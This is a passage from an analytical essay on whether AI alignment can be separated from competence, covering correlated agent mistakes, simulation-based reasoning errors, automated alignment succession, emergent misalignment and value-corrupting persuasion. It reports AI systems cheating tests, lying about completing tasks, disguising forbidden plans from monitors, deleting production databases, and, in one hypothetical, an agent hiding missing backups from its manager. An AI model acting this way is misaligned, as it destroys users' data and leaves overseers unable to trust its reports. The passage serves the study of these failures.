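One deleted database is a small problem for everyone but its owner and the owner's customers, but a popular agent runs millions of times. Let N be the number of runs in a year, e the share of runs in which the agent tries something destructive by mistake, r the share of those actions that are irreversible, and c the share of irreversible ones that checks catch in time. The expected number of irreversible losses is

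N × e × r × (1 − c).

Suppose there are 10 million runs, one in 1,000 contains a destructive mistake, 5% of those mistakes are irreversible, and checks catch 90% of the irreversible ones. Then

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 50.

At £100,000 each, 50 losses would cost £5 million a year. These figures are illustrative, but the formula lets us compare protections. Making the agent ten times less prone to error would reduce the losses to five. Separate backups that cut the irreversible share from 5% to 0.5% would do the same, and are probably much easier to arrange. A tenfold rise in use would cancel out either improvement.

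If the mistakes are independent of each other, Shah's claim holds comfortably. Fifty losses spread over a year and over fifty companies are expensive, but insurers handle larger losses. However, all copies of a model share the same training, so a situation that leads one copy to make a mistake may do the same to the rest. For example, a cloud provider might change what a common command does, and every copy of the agent might go on using it in the old way. If there is a 1% chance of such an event in any year, and it destroys 5,000 databases before anyone stops the agents, the expected loss is again 50 a year, but the losses come all at once.

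| | Independent mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average losses per year | 50 | 50 |
| Losses in most years | Between 36 and 64 | 0 |
| Losses in the worst year of a century | About 67 | 5,000 |
| Chance of ten years with no losses | Practically zero | 90% |

When mistakes are independent, developers see about one a week and can learn from them. When a mistake is shared, ten years without a loss are only weak evidence of safety. The damage is also harder to repair when it happens all at once. If one car rental firm loses its bookings, its customers can go to another firm, but not if every firm in the city loses its bookings on the same morning.

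A shared mistake also weakens the checks. Suppose the 5,000 losses are what remains after reviewers catch 90%, and the reviewers are copies of the same model. That 90% comes from experience with ordinary slips. If the reviewers misunderstand the command in the same way, they may catch nothing, and the losses would then rise to 50,000. The ask-first safeguard has the same weakness. Even if an agent fails to recognise only 1% of high-impact actions, copies that share its blind spot will all fail to ask about the same ones.

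Losing even 50,000 databases would be far less harmful than human extinction. A mistake could do damage on that scale only if agents controlled something far more dangerous than rental bookings, which is presumably one of the "specific contexts" in which a malfunction could be catastrophic. Christiano's argument to Filan also still applies, since random blunders don't keep a long series of actions directed at one terrible result. But a false belief can, because a competent system will act on it consistently and skillfully.

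### A false belief about what is real

Kosoy gave an example of a well-meaning system, Alpha, that considers whether it is inside a simulation run by another AI, Beta. The user would want Alpha to take a certain irreversible action in the simulated world, but the same action would be catastrophic for the user in the real world. If Alpha decides that it is probably in the simulation, it will carry out a sophisticated and harmful plan while trying to help. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because it works through Alpha's reasoning about what Beta might do, without Beta having to send Alpha anything.

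Some simple arithmetic shows how a careful reasoner could fall into this. Suppose Alpha thinks that Beta would run 1,000 simulations that look exactly like the real world. Alpha's observations fit all 1,001 worlds equally well, so it gives the real one a probability of 1/1,001. If the action would gain 1 unit in a simulation and lose 100 in reality, its expected value is

(1,000/1,001) × 1 − (1/1,001) × 100 ≈ 0.9.

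This is positive, so Alpha goes ahead. Looking at the world for longer wouldn't help, because the simulations would go on matching it.

Shah thought the ask-first safeguard should cover this case. If Alpha could predict that its user would say no to the irreversible action and took it anyway, Alpha wouldn't be corrigible, and it would be hard to call it intent aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not predict a refusal, because the user in the simulation would say yes. The real user might say yes too, if someone was manipulating them and Alpha's belief in the simulation had disabled its defences against manipulation.

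Shah agreed that the example showed how bad reasoning could systematically lead to an existential catastrophe, but he saw no argument that it was likely. He suggested that the first few highly capable systems might not think about simulations, or that it might be impossible to construct a hypothesis convincing enough to fool them. He especially saw no argument that this was more likely than a system pursuing a goal different from ours. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is great enough and the solution may take a long time to find.

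Shah seems right that Kosoy's scenario is less likely than a wrong goal, since it requires a system with unusual beliefs about Beta and an unusual willingness to act on them. But Kosoy, in reply, identifies a weakness in leaving competence to capability work. A tendency to be misled by simulation hypotheses wouldn't spoil a train booking or code, so customers would have no reason to complain about it before it did serious harm.

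AI agents have already made less exotic versions of Alpha's mistake. The PocketOS agent apparently believed its command would affect only a test environment, and Claude Opus 5 took a production database for a test one. The models that breached real organisations during evaluations in 2026 may have thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In each case an agent may have done real damage because it believed the consequences weren't real. These agents could have checked which system they were connected to, and developers can train them to do so or block the command until they have. Alpha has no comparable check, so its designers would have to prevent the mistake through how it weighs such hypotheses.

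## Can incompetence give a system the wrong goals?

The mistakes described so far do harm without changing anyone's goals. An agent that loses the leases still wants to help the office manager. In 2018 Christiano and Shah both acknowledged an exception, in which a well-meaning system accidentally builds a misaligned one. Incompetence can lead to the wrong goals in other ways too. A system trained on flawed work may learn wrong goals from it as well as the flaws. Or a system may settle on a rough substitute for the intended goal before it can understand the goal itself. If these things happen often, a company that leaves competence to capability work is also leaving part of alignment to it.

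### Building a misaligned successor

AI companies already use their systems to help build the next ones, and many safety researchers hope to hand over much of alignment research in the same way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, sketch how this might go. All four work at the UK's AI Security Institute. People first satisfy themselves that Agent 0 is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 then helps them work out how to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about it. The result is an estimate of

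P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence).

If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person.

Small risks add up along such a chain. Suppose each agent has a 95% chance of passing the right goal on to its successor. The chance that the goal survives ten steps is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

although nobody ever took a risk of more than 5%. To keep the ten-step figure at 90%, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

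This calculation assumes that nobody repairs a failure and that the steps fail independently, and both are probably too pessimistic. If people catch four out of five misaligned successors before deploying them, the risk per step falls to 1% and the chain holds about 90% of the time. So a lot depends on whether anyone can tell when a successor has gone wrong. Christiano's basin would also help, as long as flawed successors still accept correction. And if all ten steps depend on one shared assumption that is 95% likely to be true, the whole chain has a 95% chance of holding.

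Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can reliably judge whether a powerful system is safe. Nobody can safely give such a system the chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it proves about the system they care about. That judgement has no clear criteria, and people may get it systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to catch when AI agents do this research than when humans do. If developers train agents on human approval, the mistakes that remain will be the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

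Errors that agents share can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a misaligned successor would pass each of ten safety tests half the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that every test depends on the same false assumption about how language models work, and that the successor passes them all if so. It then passes all ten about 10% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often, though the results look just as convincing.

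Some of what looks like incompetence is a problem of motive. An agent that has learned to write whatever reviewers will approve isn't trying to do what they want, even if it has no hidden plan. Bowkis and colleagues allow for this, because an agent can cheat on its tests and still count as "not scheming" under their definition. But a well-intentioned agent could still choose a bad file name or share a false assumption with its copies.

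Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) contains what may be the best reply in defense of the split. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. In his example, an employer's checks on an employee's code may be good enough to find innocent bugs but not ones the employee has deliberately hidden. The checks are enough if the employer also has good reason to think that the employee isn't hiding anything. Good motives in an AI that does research would help in the same way, because its mistakes would at least not be designed to escape notice. This is a reason to solve motive first even if one is worried about mistakes.

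Carlsmith doesn't think good motives would be enough, however. If bad research spoils an attempt to make a system more capable, the company loses some time and money and tries again, but if it leads to a critical flaw in the argument that a system is safe, there may be no second attempt. A reader commenting on the essay on LessWrong added that companies can ultimately measure progress in capability by revenue, or by how many chips the world produces, while only fallible human judgement can measure progress in alignment. The reader concluded that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment research.

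Carlsmith is more hopeful because some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. Sometimes researchers can measure a number that should go up or down, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much other alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He is most worried about conceptual work, which researchers evaluate mainly by thinking about whether an argument is right. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else.

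### What automated researchers can do

Two studies from summer 2026 fit Carlsmith's distinction fairly well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents problems on which progress can be measured numerically. The study covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

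Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training on one chip for each attempt. They could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the team calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved,

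(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

so that a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as one half. A method's overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The team also threw out methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours and no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

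The study also includes a small case of succession, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples.

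This is encouraging for the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, but it doesn't test the part that worries them most. The score came from an automated audit of the ten failures, and Sonnet 5's task was to raise that score, so the result is little evidence about failures the audit doesn't look for. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a way such research could go wrong, because agents have nothing to improve against when nobody has written a test. They also didn't check whether the gains would last through long further training on other tasks.

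Not all the automated researchers were well-meaning. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer, which is hard to attribute to incompetence.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the other study, tested research that has no such number. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

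The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. They had sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a certain kind of change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no working method existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats and carried on with the same approach. Yet Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents were scrupulous, since they began with more exciting claims and gave them up when the evidence contradicted them.

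The same error could occur in a safety assessment. Suppose an agent looks for a hidden objective in its successor, tries a few methods, finds nothing and reports that the successor has no hidden objective. An agent with good motives could make this mistake, and the company might then deploy a misaligned system.

Still, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI systems had written them. The danger in succession comes from research that is wrong but convincing, and these papers did not convince the reviewers, who saw what was wrong with them. More competent agents might make fewer errors of this kind, or they might make the same errors in better-written papers.

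### Training on flawed work

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into helping with something harmful. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an affected model can still refuse plainly harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended ones.

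This seems to be a direct route from incompetence to bad motives. Careless programmers write insecure code, and companies train models on enormous amounts of code, some of it written by earlier models. If a well-meaning coding agent leaves security holes in its code and a company trains the agent's successor on that code, the successor might become malicious.

But a control in the original experiment suggests otherwise. The team kept the same insecure code and changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. A model fine-tuned on this version learned to write the same security holes, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The new requests had changed the apparent reason for writing the code. An assistant that slips a security hole into a stranger's program seems to wish the stranger harm, but providing one as an example for a class is helpful.

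In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 unrelated questions. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. A model fine-tuned on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

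Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones, which is the opposite of what one might expect if the damage depended on how bad the advice was. Part of the difference may come from scoring, though, because the grader treated absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them.

These wrong answers don't represent ordinary incompetence very well either, because researchers asked a model to answer incorrectly and it did so every time. In the same study, the researchers also fine-tuned on data that people had written naturally, mistakes included. With that data, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, the result depended on the fraction that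 was incorrect.

### Carelessness or malice?

One explanation, which Nadaf calls the "inference account", fits most of these findings. A language model learns from text by many authors, so it gets good at inferring what sort of author wrote a text. Fine-tuning on bad answers gives it evidence about the author it is supposed to imitate. If that evidence points to someone malicious, the model will answer questions on every subject as a malicious person might.

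Some invented numbers show why constant error is so different from occasional error. Suppose a careless author gets one answer in five wrong and a malicious one gets 19 in 20 wrong, and the model starts out thinking a careless author 1,000 times more likely. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds of malice by

0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75,

and each right answer multiplies them by

0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16.

After five wrong answers in a row, malice is more than twice as likely as carelessness. But a right answer cancels out nearly two wrong ones, so the evidence favours malice in the long run only if about 64% or more of the answers are wrong, which is a far higher error rate than ordinary careless work produces.

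Researchers have found something like this malicious author inside the models. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identified ten patterns that strongly controlled misalignment, the most powerful of which they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced the misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of similar patterns in four open models. They searched a million web documents of the kind used for training, and the closest matches were about villains, domination and deliberate harm. So fine-tuning probably brings out a bad character the model had already learned from its training data, rather than creating a new one.

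Nadaf's own results support the inference account less clearly. He worked with one model of 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems, and measured how the first step of training changed it when identical code was framed in two different ways. The insecure framing pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the educational framing did, as the account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both produced. After training, the models' answers didn't show the expected pattern. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

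This may be because emergent misalignment is weak in small models. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that the effect was most robust in large models such as GPT-4o. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can cause some emergent misalignment, though much less, and treats this as evidence that models partly forget their alignment training when they learn something new. If so, training data that seems malicious causes most of the misalignment, but a careless developer can cause a little with harmless data.

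Careless developers could also produce apparent malice by accident. Wang and colleagues caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning as well, by using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. They did this on purpose, but an engineer could do it by accidentally reversing a label. Training would then reward answers that were almost all wrong, and the model could not distinguish the typing error from a deliberate choice. Scattered bugs therefore seem fairly safe, but a single systematic bug in training might change a model's motives.

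This kind of damage seems easy to repair. After fine-tuning a model on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment with 200 harmless examples. They also found that the toxic persona sometimes became more active before the model's answers became noticeably misaligned, which might give developers an early warning.

A later finding makes it harder to be confident about repairs. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 6,000 recipes, a mix of misaligned and benign ones. Including the benign recipes suppressed the obvious misalignment, but misaligned answers came back when a question contained a reminder of the bad examples. For example, a model could give a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a fishing trip but not to one who was just bored. Wang and colleagues added their harmless examples after the bad ones instead of mixing them, so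 their repair may be more thorough. Researchers would have to check this by testing repaired models with questions that resemble the original bad data.

It is also unclear how much of this concerns goals. A chatbot that recommends robbing a bank may have no lasting aim and may only be playing a character that would give such advice. The difference would matter less if the chatbot played that character while acting as an agent with access to the company's files.

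### Learning a stand-in goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from training that contains no errors, if that goal and the right one always lead to the same behaviour during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is a 2022 experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, who trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The player runs from left to right past obstacles and monsters, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level.

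The agent still jumped and dodged skilfully, but it went to the wrong place. The researchers counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, which makes CoinRun one of the few experiments that distinguishes failures of goal from failures of skill. They also trained other agents on levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random position. The more often this happened, the less often the agents later ignored the coin.

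Training can correct a stand-in goal only when it leads to different behaviour from the intended one. If a company trains an agent on N tasks, and the two goals agree on a fraction q of them, the number of tasks that can teach the agent the difference is

N × (1 − q).

In the original version of CoinRun, q was 1, so extra practice could not have helped. If q were 0.9999, a million tasks would include 100 useful ones.

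A system can't pursue a goal that it can't represent, so its competence affects which goals it can learn. Suppose the office agent is trained from scratch. At first it doesn't know that the manager exists, let alone what she wants, but it can detect how full the drive is. If rewards go up when the drive empties, it may learn to want an empty drive. By the time it can understand the manager, it already gets nearly all the available reward, so training gives it little reason to change. It would then use its understanding of the manager to keep her from noticing the missing backups.

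CoinRun doesn't show this happening, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the agent headed for the right-hand wall because it couldn't understand coins. The coin and the wall were in the same place during training. The argument about timing goes beyond the experiment, and modern language models give us a reason to doubt it. Companies first train them to predict text, which teaches them a great deal about people, including roughly what an office manager wants, and only afterwards train them to be assistants. The bad characters that Vetter and colleagues traced to web documents were also in the model before fine-tuning, and presumably many helpful ones were too. So when developers start to shape a model's goals, they can usually choose from goals that it has already learned about.

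Even so, current models sometimes pursue a stand-in for the intended goal. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about their own models. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible task in 29% of samples. Both models seem to have learned to satisfy whoever or whatever checks the work, an aim that probably led them to do the work properly in most of their training.

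These are not pure examples of goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded for getting the coin but learned something else. If a company rewards a model for passing tests and the model learns to pass tests, it has learned exactly what the company rewarded, and the mistake is in the reward. Outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart, because they don't know what the companies rewarded.

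Ignorance isn't a good explanation for the cheating either, since a model that can write the code presumably knows what the tests are for. But incompetence may still have helped to cause it. Suppose that during training a model attempts a set of hard problems, half of them honestly and half by trying to fool the tests. Honest attempts succeed 1% of the time and cheating succeeds 20% of the time. Of all the attempts that earn a reward,

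0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

are cheats, so training mostly teaches the model to cheat. If the model were skilled enough to solve 80% of the problems honestly, only 20% of its rewards would come from cheating. On this account a system learns the stand-in because the intended goal is out of its reach, even though it understands the goal perfectly well.

Developers can avoid training on problems that are far too hard for the model, or make cheating less likely to succeed. The first option means matching tasks to the model's competence, which sounds like capability work. A habit of cheating may also spread to other behavior. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to exploit flawed tests on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

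Some of the evidence is encouraging. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had strong incentives to exaggerate their results but mostly didn't. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study reduced reward hacking and sycophancy, which are both stand-in goals in a sense. Stand-ins that someone has noticed and can measure are probably treatable, but one that has always produced the same behavior as the intended goal won't have shown up in any measurement.

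### The concept and the division of labour

In accidental succession, a system with good motives and poor judgement produces one with bad motives. Describing this failure requires the distinction between motive and competence, but the failure also threatens the division of labour between safety and capability work. If the alignment of later systems depends on how well earlier ones judge evidence, safety researchers can't simply wait for that judgement to arrive as a product feature. They need it before they face the first system whose safety they can't assess themselves, and work by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that it is lagging behind the engineering.

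Much the same is true of training on flawed work. Cause and effect are easy to distinguish, because the flaws are in the data or the grader and the bad motives are in the model that learns from them. But an engineer who checks that a grader isn't rewarding wrong answers is protecting the model's motives, whichever team she belongs to. The evidence on ordinary human errors suggests that she needs to prevent consistent errors that look deliberate, not remove every bug from the training data, which would be hopeless.

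Stand-in goals do make alignment somewhat harder to define. Christiano accepted that it may make no sense to ask whether a system is aligned with someone it can't recognise. While the office agent is too simple to represent the manager, its lack of understanding and its lack of the right goal are the same problem, and nobody could fix one and leave the other for later. Once it can represent her, they are separate problems again, and an agent that understands her wishes but still wants an empty drive is clearly misaligned. Language models can represent people before anyone trains them to be assistants, so the difficulty applies mainly to systems that learn their goals and their knowledge of the world at the same time, as the CoinRun agent did.

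## Are moral and philosophical mistakes a matter of competence?

Suppose the office manager is writing her will and asks her agent whether she owes anything to people who will be born centuries from now. The agent sincerely tries to help and writes a brilliant argument that she owes them nothing, but it contains a mistake that neither of them notices. She changes her mind, rewrites the will and asks the agent to help her convince her friends.

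The agent was aligned throughout by Christiano's definition. It was trying to do what she wanted when it wrote the argument, and it still is now that she wants something else. It lacked philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about values, ethics and other questions with no agreed test of the answer. The split therefore puts this mistake in the same category as the lost leases. But while the manager will eventually look for the leases, she may never try to recover her old values, because she would judge the change by her new ones.

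Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, objected to Shah and Christiano in 2018 that the split moved several urgent problems out of "alignment" and into "competence", which implied that they could wait. The problems were helping people understand their own values, protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems, and avoiding corrupting them while sincerely trying to help.

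### How help could corrupt

Wei Dai saw no reason to think that human values were free of two well-known weaknesses of machine learning. Learned systems often fail in situations unlike the ones they were trained on. They also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has searched for because they produce an absurd result.

An aligned AI could expose weaknesses in human values and moral judgment in several ways. It could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. It could invent things that part of us finds irresistible, like stronger versions of video games or social media. It could produce, at our request, moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. And it could end up searching for adversarial examples to our values just by looking for ways to make the world better for us.

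To see how that last one works, suppose one plan in 1,000 is terrible but the manager would mistakenly rate it above every good plan. If a human adviser shows her ten plans, there is about a 1% chance that one of them is such a plan. An AI that searches a million plans for the one she would rate highest will find about 1,000 such plans and recommend one of them.

Wei Dai accepted that new technologies would change people's values even without AI, but he worried that AI would speed up technology more than it sped up moral and philosophical progress. He was less worried about technology that made people smarter, because it would probably speed up both about equally.

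Manipulation is a separate problem, because alignment doesn't prevent it. If Alice wants to manipulate Bob, an AI aligned with Alice will help her. Shah hoped that Bob's own AI would protect him if it was about as capable as Alice's, but he acknowledged that defence might be much harder than attack. He was less optimistic about this than about helping people understand their values, because a defender has to be very competent from the start.

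### Are wrong arguments persuasive?

In 2018 nobody had good evidence that AI systems could out-argue people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides some. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

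In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people about 13.9 points further than the control conversation did. The debaters were less persuasive, even after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
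|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

So most of the advantage seems to come from how much information the AI can supply. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all human and AI conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's impression that the persuader had lied or made things up.

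This supports one premise of Wei Dai's argument, that people can find wrong arguments about as convincing as right ones. If so, the manager can't protect herself from her agent's honest mistake just by reading carefully. The evidence on accuracy is only correlational, though, because the researchers did not randomly assign who heard false claims.

The study doesn't test his other premises. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, so we can't infer from their success how often a system that is trying to help would produce a bad moral argument. An opinion about UK policy is also much easier to change than a deeply held value. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

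In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised an average of 14.7 pence more per person, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants in all four experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a trusted friend might be more persuasive than a debater. But people talk to AI systems repeatedly, and nobody knows whether the effects of many conversations add up. If ten conversations each caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points in the same direction, the total would be 19 points, but the later ones might have no effect.

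Hackenburg and colleagues expect the accuracy of AI persuasion to depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems, since audiences seem unable to filter out false claims. This is close to Wei Dai's view that AI developers should treat the problem as their own.

### How large is the risk?

Christiano agreed in 2018 that the corruption of values was a real problem. He thought it was technically even further from alignment than other safety problems, and that it deserved its own name. He and Wei Dai disagreed mainly about its size. Christiano's estimate for misalignment came to about 0.3% of the future's value a year, and Wei Dai thought the risk from corrupted values was comparable. If corrupted values would destroy nearly all of the future's value, Wei Dai's figure of more than 20% implies a yearly loss at least as large as Christiano's estimate for misalignment.

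When Christiano guessed that work on changing values was ten times less valuable, Wei Dai first took him to mean that the loss would be a tenth as large, or 2%. Christiano replied that he meant the cost-effectiveness of the work, not the amount at stake. Even a very large problem can be a poor choice for a researcher if more research would barely reduce it.

He also sketched what a good argument for Wei Dai's position might look like. Human values might be so sensitive to their environment that a single generation of change could halve the value of the future, and there might be a 50% chance that AI will speed up such change far more than it speeds up our understanding of how to prevent it. For the argument to work, that understanding would also have to make a practical difference, and our present understanding would have to be poor but improvable.

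Christiano didn't multiply these numbers, but doing so is instructive. If every other step is certain, the expected loss is

50% × 50% = 25%,

which is slightly more than the 20% he gave for misalignment. If the sensitivity of values, the usefulness of understanding and the room to improve it each have only an even chance of being real, the loss falls to about 3%. So the two men could agree on both of the figures in the sketch and still disagree about priorities.

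Christiano had two main doubts about the remaining steps. First, he thought people who cared about the problem already knew roughly how to avoid it once AI was aligned, by shielding their values from competitive pressure. In the extreme case, a person could reflect in isolation for as long as they liked while aligned AI systems managed their resources, and take control only when they were ready. Second, he thought most people don't care how their values change, so understanding the process better wouldn't help much.

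Wei Dai drew the opposite conclusion from people's indifference. If users don't care, the designers of AI systems have more influence over how users' values develop, and it is easier to convince a few designers than everyone who will use their products. This seems right, but it also means that a few designers' mistakes could do a great deal of damage.

They also disagreed about how to describe the problem. Christiano preferred to say that society's values will evolve and that we have preferences about how. Wei Dai thought this assumed there are no objective moral truths. He pointed out that mathematicians want to believe what is true, and don't just have preferences about how their beliefs evolve. If there are moral truths, someone could reflect exactly as they prefer and still reach the wrong answer, and a philosophically competent AI could warn them.

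Christiano replied that by "what H wants" he had always meant something idealised that would account for considerations H had missed. On this reading, the manager's agent should have aimed at what she would want if she weren't misled. Because it did, it was still aligned, but its mistake was worse than buying the wrong fruit.

### Is this a problem for AI researchers?

Shah thought the problem was mostly social coordination. He considered two extreme cases. In one, the people who operate AI systems agree that metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy well, is hard and that humanity needs to work it out. Shah was fairly hopeful about this case because people who no longer had to worry about food or disease could deliberate for a long time, and well-motivated AI systems would help by suggesting arguments people hadn't considered.

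In the other case, where the operators don't care about metaphilosophy, Shah was very pessimistic that an AI would help with it. The AI would have to go against what its operators wanted even on reflection, and he couldn't see where it would get such an aim or why anyone would use such an AI. He therefore preferred to try to influence the operators, for example by writing publicly about the need for a long period of deliberation before humanity settles space. He was "weakly optimistic" that people would manage to coordinate.

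Wei Dai asked why this optimism didn't also apply to motive. If people can coordinate that well, they could stop AI development until someone has solved alignment, so alignment wouldn't be urgent either. Shah answered that AI development was already under way, while norms about how to use advanced AI were still forming. He also thought people would more readily accept limits on their future selves. For example, it is easier to give up an early trip to Mars if you are about to get a hovercar. Wei Dai pointed out that AI development had once been new too, and asked whether the same argument would have been good then.

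On the technical side, he also suggested that researchers try to build an AI at least as good at helping with philosophical questions as with technical ones. Its users could ask whether a new technology was likely to corrupt them, or whether an argument that had moved them was sound or merely manipulative. Even failure would be useful, because policymakers are unlikely to accept very costly restrictions until researchers have tried hard enough to show that there is no easier solution.

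Shah's argument works best for operators who would refuse help. It applies less well to the office manager, who asked a moral question because she wanted a good answer. She needed an agent that was better at philosophy, since she and the agent both had good motives and no agreement between governments would have removed the mistake from the agent's argument.

### Amplifying one person

Another argument from 2018, by zhukeepa, the commenter who proposed a standard for recognising high-impact actions, goes further and denies that philosophical competence can be separated from alignment at all. In zhukeepa's thought experiment, pressing a button makes one person of your choice a quadrillion times more powerful. That person thinks much faster, becomes more intelligent and has enough resources to overpower everyone else. zhukeepa asks for whom it would be safe to press the button.

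Good motives may not be enough to make someone safe with permanent power over the world. Anyone you choose will have a human brain and upbringing, and will almost certainly care about humanity's future to some extent. But zhukeepa thought that an angsty teenager or a naive negative utilitarian might kill everyone. Others might fall into an "epistemic pit", a wrong conclusion that takes them an enormous or even infinite time to escape. Someone with permanent power also has much less reason than people in ordinary life to listen to those who disagree. They might do something irreversible before they understood it, such as building a superintelligence without appreciating the risks.

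What zhukeepa called "metaphilosophical competence" would prevent these failures. According to zhukeepa's weakly held intuitions, fewer than 100 living people had enough of it to give them a better than even chance of avoiding irreversible catastrophe, and the number might be below ten, or zero.

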